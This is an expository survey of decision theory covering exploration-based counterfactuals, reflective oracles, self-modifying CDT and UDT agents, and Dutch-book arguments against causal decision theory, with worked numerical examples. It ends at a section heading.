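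Before reporting, the agent receives an observation and a prior. The observation gives information about a hidden state of the world and reveals whether the agent is about to explore. The prior gives accurate probabilities for everything in the problem, including the agent's own behaviour.

An agent that updates on the observation in an ordinary round learns that it won't explore. It will then take only the action that looks best, so evaluating any other action requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that ignores the observation avoids this because exploration gives every action a nonzero prior probability, but it also loses the information the observation gives about the hidden state. Stiennon describes the second agent as okay but not great.

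The set-up imitates an agent that keeps thinking about its own program, with the observation standing in for the extra thinking. At first the agent doesn't know what it will do and can explore. Later it has worked out its choice, and the alternatives have become impossible.

A successful agent must earn a lot and have an accurate estimate for the action it takes. A problem can have more than one solution, and the agent must meet both requirements in all of them. A commenter called exploration a hack, arguing that a good agent should manage with the uncertainty it naturally has before it finishes deliberating. The person who replied agreed, but treated this as a separate question from how to build counterfactuals.

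### Thin and thick counterfactuals

In *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, Stiennon considers someone who guesses heads before seeing that a coin has landed tails. The obvious view is that if she had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. This keeps the coin fixed and varies the guess. But one could instead keep fixed the mismatch between the guess and the coin, in which case the coin would have landed heads.

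Suppose a correct guess wins a prize. The obvious answer implies that she would have won by guessing tails, while the silly one implies that she would have lost no matter what she guessed. No record of guesses and tosses can show which answer is right, because if the coin is fair and independent of the guess, whether the two match is also independent of the guess.

A thin counterfactual is any rule of this kind that fits the probabilities. Given an action A and another variable Y, the rule picks a variable Z that is independent of A and that, together with A, carries the same information as A and Y. To consider a different action, the agent keeps Z fixed and changes A. In the example, Z can be either the coin or whether the guess matches it. A thick counterfactual also specifies which of these rules is right. Pearl's causal models do this, since they represent the coin as unaffected by the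 guess. Stiennon points out that nobody had formalised a thick notion for logical facts, such as the output of a program, where the agent may have only a joint distribution.

One commenter suggested keeping the simpler variable fixed, but recognised that which variable is simpler depends on the vocabulary. If the match is the basic variable, the coin becomes the compound one. Stiennon instead proposes letting the agent use the thin counterfactual under which it expects the most utility.

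### A prior that describes its own user

The agent's behaviour depends on the prior, and the prior has to describe that behaviour accurately. Such a prior might not exist, so Stiennon relies on a device that *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced for programs that reason about one another.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with even odds, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This isn't a contradiction,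 because the definition allows either answer when the true probability equals p. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for every such program at once.

They also use the oracle to build CDT agents, which play a Nash equilibrium when they meet. For every Nash equilibrium, there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it. The same programs can therefore behave differently under different oracles, which is a good reason to test an agent in every solution.

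*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can produce better and better approximations of some reflective oracles, although it can never determine how close it has come. Reflective oracles are therefore less remote from real computers than they sound. Meulemans and colleagues use them, and a variant of their own, to ensure that an agent with a self-model includes its true policy among its hypotheses.

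### Choosing a map

In Stiennon's environment, each observation encodes the hidden state and whether the agent is exploring, and if so with which action. The agent can work out the exploration part from the prior. It doesn't know which observations in exploratory rounds go with the same hidden state as a given observation in ordinary rounds. A map is a guess about this, and each map gives a thin counterfactual. For a given map, the agent evaluates an action as follows:

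1. Use the map to infer the hidden state from the observation.
2. Forget the observation, but remember the state.
3. Condition on the action, given that state.

Forgetting the observation makes exploration possible again, so every action has a nonzero probability. For each map, the agent forgets the observation and calculates the expected utility under the prior and that map. It then uses the map with the highest expected utility.

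Here is an example with two equally likely states, two actions, a reward of 1 when the action matches the state and 0 otherwise, and exploration on 10% of rounds. With the right map, the agent matches the state in every ordinary round and in half of the exploratory ones, so it earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 per round.

Now take an agent that has only a wrong map, which swaps the two states in exploratory rounds. Whenever exploration produces a match, this agent credits the reward to the same action in the other state, where that action doesn't match. Let p be the chance that it matches the state in an ordinary round, and suppose this is the same in both states. Each action comes up through exploration in 5% of rounds, so the agent's estimates are

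matching: 0.9p / (0.05 + 0.9p)

not matching: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9(1 − p)).

| Chance of matching in ordinary rounds (p) | Estimate for matching | Estimate for not matching | Can the agent go on like this? | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.053 | Yes | 0.05 |
| About 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.947 | Yes, because the estimates tie | 0.947 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 1 | No, it would stop matching | |

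(The estimates also tie when p is about 0.003, where the agent earns 0.053.)

In the top row, the agent earns nothing except during exploration. It estimates the value of the action it takes at 0.053, close to the true value of 0, so it does well on the accuracy test despite earning almost nothing.

An agent that can choose between the maps does not get stuck there. Given the prior from the top row, the right map predicts a reward of 1 in every ordinary round, for an average of 0.95. The wrong map predicts 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.053, or about 0.097. The agent therefore uses the right map and starts matching, which means the prior cannot accurately describe it.

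### The two theorems

Stiennon's accuracy theorem applies to ordinary rounds. If utility never exceeds U_max and the exploration rate is ε, then with probability at least 1 − √ε, the estimate for the action taken is within 4U_max√ε of its true value. With exploration on one round in 10,000, the estimate is off by at most 4% of U_max at least 99% of the time. With 10% exploration, the error bound exceeds U_max, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

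The other theorem states that the agent earns as much as one that knew the right map:

E(U) = (ε/n) Σ_a E(U | A = a) + (1 − ε) E[max_a E(U | A = a, S)],

where n is the number of actions and S is the hidden state. In the example, this is the 0.95.

The proof of this theorem has a gap. It assumes that the agent's average utility in ordinary rounds equals its highest estimate, but a wrong map can make that estimate too high. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, again with 10% exploration.

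| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The best possible average is 0.7225, from taking action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. But if the agent did this, a map that swaps the states only when the agent explores action 2 would give action 2 a value of 1 in state 1. That map would predict more utility than the right one, so the agent would adopt it and switch to action 2, which means the best policy is not a solution. In one solution, the agent takes action 2 in about 20% of ordinary rounds in state 1 and averages about 0.714.

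The loss is only about 1%, and the accuracy theorem implies that it shrinks towards zero as exploration becomes rarer. Still, it shows the risk of choosing the model that predicts the most utility, since this favours models that overestimate utility. The agent's own results limit the overestimate, because the more often it takes an overrated action, the more the disappointing results count in its estimate.

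### Whether the selection is circular

The agent doesn't need one counterfactual model in order to choose another, because it can calculate a map's predicted utility from the prior and the map alone. The selection rule depends on how much utility would result if the agent used a particular map, which looks like another counterfactual that would need its own model. Stiennon answers that the agent is a program, and that there is a definite fact about what a program computes when it is given a different map.

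That answer seems right as far as the calculation goes, but it depends on two things that the designer chose and that the agent can't choose by comparing maps. The first is the prior, which the calculation keeps fixed while it varies the map, although an agent that used another map might behave differently and so need a different prior. The second is how exploration works. The right map does well only because exploration in the environment doesn't depend on the hidden state, and so tests each action fairly.

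Stiennon concedes that the agent would fail Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up the bridge under agents that cross for bad reasons. The environment would have to be modified to represent this problem, because exploratory and deliberate actions have the same results in it. In the modified version, the agent would avoid crossing. Stiennon suspects that the remedy is for the agent to explore at every stage of its reasoning, but hadn't worked this out.

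The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where paying benefits only an agent for whom the coin landed the other way. *Two types of updatelessness* distinguishes this from cases in which ignoring information benefits the agent that ignores it, such as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor. Stiennon's agent has only the second type of updatelessness, which benefits the agent itself. A commenter on *Two types of updatelessness* objects that an agent should accept an offer today to become one that pays tomorrow, so any agent that can rewrite itself will end up with both types.

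### Rewriting oneself before a prediction

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* praises a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, but notes that this version still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would approach self-improvement if it could rewrite itself. The incentives for self-modification are easier to see in a simple CDT agent.

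Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If it changes nothing, both will defect and get 1. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it will cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and get 2. Rewriting itself then causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it. But if the agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it declines, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same at both times, and only the moment from which it measures causal effects has changed.

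An EDT agent can have a similar incentive. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it would ordinarily take both boxes, but MacDermott and colleagues note that it would accept a binding commitment to take only one if the large box is full.

When a CDT agent rewrites itself, the best replacement by its own standard is an agent that always does what would have had the best causal effects, as judged at the moment of rewriting. This successor is not an FDT agent. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes how it handles Newcomb's problem. The figures assume a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

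| Whose code the predictor examined | What the successor does | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| The successor's | Takes one box | $990,000 |
| The original agent's, before it wrote the successor | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |

Any agents the successor creates will keep the same dividing line, so they will continue to lose money because of the original model whenever a prediction relies on the old code.

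Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code and can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides.

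The agent would do best to modify itself to refuse to pay, since the researcher could foresee this from the original code and would leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher already has the old code, so no change it makes now can affect the prediction. If it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, it concludes that refusing would cost $150 million and paying only $100 million. Such an agent might even pay $49 million to prevent the change. It loses at least $100 million, while an agent that reasoned about everything its algorithm controls would have lost nothing.

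*Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* points out something odd about an argument in which a designer outside the universe uses CDT to conclude that an agent inside it should run FDT. If the argument shows that CDT is mistaken, it is unclear why anyone should trust a conclusion reached with it. The post replies that using CDT this way is part of reaching a reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and judgements until they fit together. That may reassure a theorist, but it doesn't help the agent facing the researcher, because that agent has already used CDT to evaluate the change and rejected it.

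An agent might also stop the exploration that keeps its counterfactuals accurate. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that agents that judge the future by their present utility function make only harmless changes to themselves. But since exploration usually lowers expected utility, such an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. In the matching example, an agent with the right map would earn 1 per round without exploration, instead of 0.95 with it. Stiennon's agent can't stop exploring, because the environment imposes the exploration. If it could, it would have no way to evaluate the actions it no longer takes.

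### Agents that keep their decision rule

Demski and colleagues, in *Understanding Trust*, look for conditions under which an agent does not want to change its decision rule. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to give it up. Their theorems, which they present as sketches, cover two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). Both versions use the agent's prior beliefs to condition on its behaviour, but UDT 1.1 selects a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 selects the response to one observation at a time.

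The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does no better than one that only pretends to, as long as the two behave alike afterwards. Every policy that includes rewriting therefore has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The assumption allows for Newcomb's predictor, which responds to what the agent would do, but not for the troll under the bridge, which responds to why the agent crosses.

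Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do and there is no later self for it to trust. UDT 1.0 is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows which occasion it is on, so it treats the two choices separately. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability g, it expects $10g from pressing green and $5(1 − g) from pressing red, so it presses green only if g is above one third. An agent that expects to press red on the other occasion may therefore press red both times and get only $5, and would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

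One theorem avoids this by assuming that the agent's separate choices never conflict with the best overall policy. Demski and colleagues consider that assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent trusts itself only because the assumption rules out bad decisions. Another theorem gives the agent a better reason to trust itself. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 in future, though not which actions it will take, and concludes that it needn't constrain its future choices. But this theorem allows each rewrite to change the agent's response to only one other observation, and the agent must still expect its choices not to conflict. It must also never underestimate how good its best future choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

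An agent can also keep its decision rule and still do badly if its prior is poor. The early beliefs of an agent that reasons by logical induction can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best by those beliefs may be terrible. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to behave as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it. They list conditions that might achieve this but don't prove that the conditions are sufficient.

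According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, from early 2026, a follow-up paper called *Communication & Trust* relaxes some of the assumptions by dropping the special category of self-modifying actions and giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. The *Abram Demski* page from MATS, a research mentoring programme, describes a newer project on agents that do update on what they observe. The project represents human progress and AI progress as two logical inductors to study when one should trust the other.

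## Bets against agents whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. The person offering the bets doesn't need to know more than the agent does. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the weather. Demski uses a Dutch book to argue that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations, at least for every action it thinks it might take.

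Demski's first version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses Death in Damascus. An agent that intervenes on its act gives itself an even chance of escape, so while choosing a city it accepts a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it escapes. Once it has chosen, it expects Death to be there. The bookie then offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it escapes, and it accepts. If it escapes, the two payments of 3 cancel out, so the agent loses 0.5 either way.

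### Buying the bet and selling it back

A more rigorous version, from October 2020, applies to any action a whose interventional expectation c differs from its conditional expectation e. If e is higher than c, the bookie offers a bet that pays the agent U − c if it takes action a, and nothing if it doesn't. (If U turns out lower than c, the agent pays the bookie the difference.) If e is lower than c, the bet pays c − U instead.

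Before the agent decides, its own later act is one more uncertain event, so it values the bet as it would any other:

P(A = a) × |e − c|.

While deciding, the agent evaluates each act by intervening. If it supposes that it takes a, it expects a utility of c, so it values the bet at c − c = 0. If it supposes any other act, the bet is void and also worth 0. The agent will therefore sell the bet back for any positive price.

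In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The opaque box is then full with probability one half, so taking one box has an interventional value of $500,000 and a conditional value of $990,000. A bookie offers the agent a bet that pays $500,000 if the agent takes one box and finds it full, and costs $500,000 if the agent takes one box and finds it empty. In advance, the bet is worth 0.5 × $490,000 = $245,000 to the agent, so the agent buys it for $2,000. Just before the agent chooses, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for $1,000.

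| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bet | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Sells the bet for $1,000 | $501,000 | $502,000 |

These are the agent's interventional estimates, leaving out the $2,000 it has already paid. Selling the bet looks $1,000 better than keeping it with either act, so the agent sells and ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had never met the bookie. An agent that uses conditional expectations would also buy the bet, but it would then take one box and keep the bet, still expecting it to pay out $490,000.

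Demski again uses "CDT" for any theory that relies on counterfactuals, so the argument also applies to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Suppose a predictor is good but knows less than the agent about what the agent will choose. Given what the agent knows, its act is then no evidence about the prediction, so conditioning favours taking two boxes. If the agent's theory still favours one box, a bookie can exploit the agent's expectations, which Demski considers an unfortunate result.

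### Objections to the argument

The agent must give some chance to action *a*. The table shows how much the bet is worth in advance if the agent is less likely to take one box.

| Chance of taking one box | Interventional value of one box | Most the agent would pay for the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $245,000 |
| 1% | $19,800 | $9,702 |
| 0.1% | $10,980 | $979 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 |

A causal theorist can reply that the bottom row is the realistic one. The agent knows how it makes decisions, so it should know that it will take both boxes. Intervening and conditioning then give the same value for taking both boxes, $11,000, and the agent loses no money from their different values for taking one box. Demski accepts that the Dutch book fails in this case. A weaker complaint is that the agent would still rank "take one box and sell at a loss" above "take one box", but nobody can profit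 from that ranking because the agent never acts on it.

Demski's main answer is that realistic agents usually don't know for certain what they will do. An agent that reasons by logical induction, for example, can run a deterministic decision procedure and still be unsure of its output until the procedure finishes. Demski also points out that causal theorists can't always assume the agent is certain of its action, because in Death in Damascus their theory is supposed to leave the agent wavering between the cities.

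Alex Mennen objected that the argument can fail even if the agent gives every action some chance. Suppose the agent plans to take both boxes but explores by taking one box on 1% of runs, and the predictor foresees these runs as well as any others. The agent pays $2,000 for the bet. On the other 99% of runs, it takes both boxes and sells the bet, which is then worthless, for $1,000. If the bet still stands on exploratory runs, the agent gains about $970,000 from it on each one. Averaged over all runs, the agent gains about $8,700 and the bookie loses the same amount.

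Demski replied that CDT is meant to advise every agent, including those that explore, and that it still advises this agent to sell the bet when taking one box. Demski conceded that the agent itself is not Dutch-booked. So Mennen's objection succeeds against the claim that exploring agents lose money, but the criticism of CDT's advice remains.

Mennen also considered agents that are unsure of their choice only because they expect to learn something before making it. What they learn may change their expectations, so an agent that buys the bet may not want to sell it later. This doesn't protect the agent in the Newcomb example, because that agent will take both boxes and sell the worthless bet whatever it has learned. But it weakens the claim that the argument covers every decision problem.

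Another objection is that the bookie profits from the agent's ignorance of its own choice. If the bookie knew that the agent would take both boxes, it could simply charge the agent $300 for a ticket that pays $800 if the agent takes one box. The agent would value the ticket at $400 in advance, then take both boxes anyway. Demski's bookie doesn't need that knowledge, because the two prices guarantee a profit whichever act the agent chooses. The agent also can't justify the sale by what it has learned since buying the bet. It will sell no matter what it learns, so it should have foreseen this and refused to buy.

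The argument also assumes that the bets leave the probabilities of the actions unchanged. A commenter objected that buying a bet on its own action could make an agent more likely to take that action. Demski suggested making the bet a thousandth of the size, so that it matters less than everything else at stake, but admitted that this is not completely convincing. A tiny bet could still change which of two closely matched actions the agent takes.

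In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) raises a similar difficulty for Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which people choose their boxes and then bet on whether the prediction was right. A predictor that relies on records of past choices would need records of people who knew about the bet, because knowing about it would change some of their choices. Neal, who defends CDT, argues that no ordinary method of prediction could produce this problem, and that if the predictor instead simulates people's thoughts, CDT and EDT recommend the same sensible decision. A real bookie would likewise have to check that the bets in Demski's argument change nothing, which Demski can stipulate.

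### An offer of two boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler way to profit from a CDT agent. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
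|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities for these three predictions. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least an even chance of containing the $3. A CDT buyer doesn't revise these chances when he supposes that he buys that box, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and buys it.

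The box he buys contains money only if the seller has made a mistake. She pays out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of $0.25 to her. An EDT buyer takes this into account and buys nothing.

Unlike the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, the buyer can't say that he was given poor options, because he could have declined and lost nothing. The seller also has a reason to look for such buyers, whereas nobody gains by handing out Newcomb's boxes.

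The seller can profit without being a very good predictor. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of the boxes at at least $1.05. The seller pays out 0.45 × 2.10 = 94.5 cents on average and keeps 5.5 cents. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

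Adding an earlier offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. A CDT buyer now treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event. He knows he will buy a box and probably find it empty, for an expected loss of 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers, but he can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday.

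A CDT agent also changes its mind in Newcomb's problem, but there the prediction is made in between, which explains the change. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the only difference is in how CDT treats present and future choices.

### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would earn the buyer 50 cents on average, as in the similar problem where a predictor simulated the agent. But a CDT buyer never strictly prefers tossing a coin, so CDT permits the buyer to break ties predictably. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin then causes a loss, so the CDT buyer chooses without one and is predictable again.

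Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the offer exploits the wrong version of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer use the beliefs he held before deliberating, but Schwarz thinks a choice should maximise expected utility by the beliefs the buyer has when he makes it. As the buyer becomes confident that he will buy box 1, he should also become confident that it is empty, so box 2 looks better. Buying neither isn't stable either, because a buyer who expects to decline also expects both boxes to be full. Schwarz advises the buyer to remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an EDT buyer, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

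If the seller can foresee the buyer's indecision, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz feels that declining is still better than buying, but also understands the view that rationality doesn't settle the choice. This is little help to a computer program whose source code the seller has read, because she can foresee how its indecision will end as easily as anything else it does.

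In Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?*, the same approach works better against a bet devised by Ahmed. An agent can press a button, which costs it $1 if a reliable predictor expected it to press and earns it $1 otherwise. It can then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents or losing $1.50. Pressing and betting loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. An agent that expects to press may still find pressing better, since not pressing would probably make the prediction wrong and cost it $1.50. But not pressing is also a stable choice, and an agent that expects not to press expects to gain 50 cents. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT selects the best stable choice, so the agent doesn't press and avoids the certain loss.

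Schwarz finds a case from Gallow harder to answer. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the one before. If the agent is confident that the predictor foresaw its choices, it expects the next box to be worth $100 more than its own, whether it thinks the predictor expected it to keep its box or to swap. So CDT recommends swapping, and an agent that swaps ends up with the $0 box and loses $60. An EDT agent doesn't swap and breaks even. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has put a debt in the CDT agent's first box and nothing in the EDT agent's, which explains the CDT agent's loss but doesn't remove it.

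Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, agrees with causal theorists that a guaranteed loss over several choices doesn't prove irrationality. In another of Ahmed's problems, a CDT agent could guarantee itself a gain of $25 but instead makes two choices that guarantee a loss of $15. Spencer treats the agent before and after its first choice as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. By its own estimates, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but together they do badly. If defecting is rational when the players are two people, it may also be rational when they are one person at two times.

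This defence doesn't cover every loss. Suppose an agent can take $35, or enter a room with a $40 envelope and two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in the box it expects her not to take, or $50 in each if it expects her to take the envelope. Once inside, a CDT agent would value at least one box at $50 or more and leave the envelope. She knows this, so she expects her box to be empty and takes the $35 instead. Unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma, her earlier and later selves both rate entering the room and taking a box above $35. Spencer thinks that she is right to protect herself from her later choice, but that a rational agent would never need to.

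Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, answers that a CDT agent can take the envelope if she dislikes risk. If she thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, she may well prefer a sure $40. Dislike of risk could also lead the buyer to decline the seller's offer, which is an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. But the seller could raise the contents of the boxes from $3 to $3.90 and still make a small profit, and the buyer would then need a stronger dislike of risk to decline.

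Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a related change to CDT, in which the buyer uses several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for that option. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better under every set.

They are less hopeful about having the buyer follow the plan he would have committed to at the start. Following that plan stops him from paying on Monday, but he still buys a box if Tuesday's offer is the only decision. It also makes his choices depend on irrelevant events. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The best plan as of Thursday is to take one box. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would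 come after the scan, and he would take both.

There are also problems in which EDT earns less than some versions of CDT. In a game from *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024), a player sees how a coin landed and announces "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. An EDT player says "up" on heads and "down" on tails, which lets the demon guess correctly, and she averages 42. A player who follows Gallow's version of CDT always says "up", which gives the demon no information, and she averages 127. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently argue from who gets richer. This is a fair warning about average winnings, but the EDT player only wins less, whereas the buyer of the boxes gives away money he could have kept.

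Some Dutch books also work against EDT agents. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone may wake more than once without remembering the earlier times. Agents who assign beliefs by thirding can face a certain loss in this problem whether they follow CDT or EDT, and so can CDT agents who assign beliefs by halfing. The paper suggests that CDT fails because it gives weight to outcomes that the agent knows can't happen.

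### Counterfactuals that need only be right about the act taken

If a gap between the two expectations costs an agent money, the agent can close it by using conditioning to compute counterfactuals. However, such an agent won't cross Troll Bridge, because it proves that crossing would lead to an explosion. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries to avoid both problems by treating counterfactuals as the agent's own beliefs, subject to a few consistency rules.

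Under the loosest version, which Demski calls permissive CDT, the main rule is that counterfactuals must be right about the act the agent takes. With C(X | a) for "if the agent took action a, X would happen", the rule is

C(X | a) and a together imply X.

The agent can therefore refute a counterfactual by taking the action and observing the result. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration, so it tries an apparently inferior action only if it expects to learn something useful. An agent that was forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world, if one were available.

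Demski thinks permissive CDT is wrong, partly because of the Dutch book and partly because of what the agent fails to learn. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with $1 in the small box, $10 or nothing in the large one, and a perfect predictor. Its main hypothesis is that its act doesn't affect what is in the large box. A rival hypothesis is that taking one box always yields $10 and taking both always yields $1. On one round, the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both.

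| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Main hypothesis, before the choice | $5 | $6 |
| Rival hypothesis, before the choice | $10 | $1 |
| Main hypothesis, after taking one box and getting $10 | $10 | $11 |

The rival hypothesis was right about the act the agent took. But the agent now believes that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, and no later result can correct this, because that round is over. On rounds when it is sure of taking both boxes, both hypotheses predict that it will get $1, so it learns nothing about which is right. Demski expects that the main hypothesis could survive indefinitely, but left this for others to check. Sam Eisenstat once defended the agent's position, arguing that the predictor might be rewarding it for experimenting and might not reward a settled habit of taking one box. Eisenstat later accepted the Dutch book argument.

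### Crossing the bridge without a gap to bet on

Demski prefers restrictive CDT, a version with enough rules that, given good feedback, the agent's counterfactual expectations gradually come to match its conditional ones. The agent must not compute either expectation from the other, because a proof about an action would then change both. Suppose it currently expects +10 from crossing the bridge and 0 from staying, by either method.

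| | As things are | If it could prove that crossing leads to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation for crossing | +10 | −10 |
| Counterfactual expectation for crossing | +10 | +10 |
| What the agent does | Crosses | Crosses |

The argument for staying relied on the claim that a proof that crossing leads to −10 would stop the agent from crossing for any good reason. Here the agent would cross despite the proof because its counterfactual expectation is still +10. The troll accepts that reason, so the bridge stays up and crossing yields +10. The proof would therefore not make its conclusion true, and the agent can't use Löb's theorem to obtain the proof. Without it, the agent's conditional expectation can stay at +10 too. The case in the right-hand column never occurs, so a bookie never finds a difference to exploit.

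The troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski considers that version unfair, because it would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an EDT agent, and EDT agents don't cross either. The agent would then not have overlooked any sensible way to cross.

Demski doesn't provide a set of rules that would make the expectations match. One proposal is to add further axioms to permissive CDT. Another is to base counterfactuals on bets that are refunded to the agent if it doesn't take the action. In the example with $1 and $10, the rival hypothesis would then lose nothing on the option the agent didn't choose, and could gain influence by being right about the one it did. Ordinary conditional probabilities already work like refunded bets, but they have to agree with any proof that an action leads to a particular result. Demski wants bets that don't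 automatically agree with such proofs, which means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it is well defined. These bets would probably still need a chicken rule, but Demski argues that the agent could still cross, because it might do so due to a high expectation rather than the rule.

Even a successful construction would need conditions that let the agent learn. An agent that expects an untried action to be catastrophic may reasonably never try it, so its counterfactual and conditional expectations for that action could differ forever. Demski suggests that a human supervisor could help by correcting estimates that look badly wrong, including those for actions the agent doesn't take. The proposal also leaves counterfactual mugging unsolved, because the agent still updates on what it observes.

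Demski described the 2021 proposal as a work in progress, with no concrete construction of an agent that meets all the requirements. The later theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern agents that evaluate their behaviour by conditioning on it, so they don't provide that construction.

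## What to hold fixed if the choice was already determined

An agent that intervenes on its act supposes a different choice and holds fixed everything the choice doesn't affect. This may be impossible if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at any one time allow only one course of events.

Suppose a woman raises her arm. If determinism is true, the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together entail that she raises it, and she can't influence either. As Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, she therefore can't hold both the past and the laws fixed when she asks what would have happened if she had kept her arm down. She has to suppose a different past, a broken law, or a contradiction.

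Supposing a contradiction causes problems. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that nobody can assign a sensible utility to an act in a state of the world that rules the act out. But the reasoning that favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem gives such combinations a probability above zero, so the agent cannot calculate an expected utility. Most theorists therefore suppose that either the laws or the past would have been different.

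### A small miracle or a slightly different past

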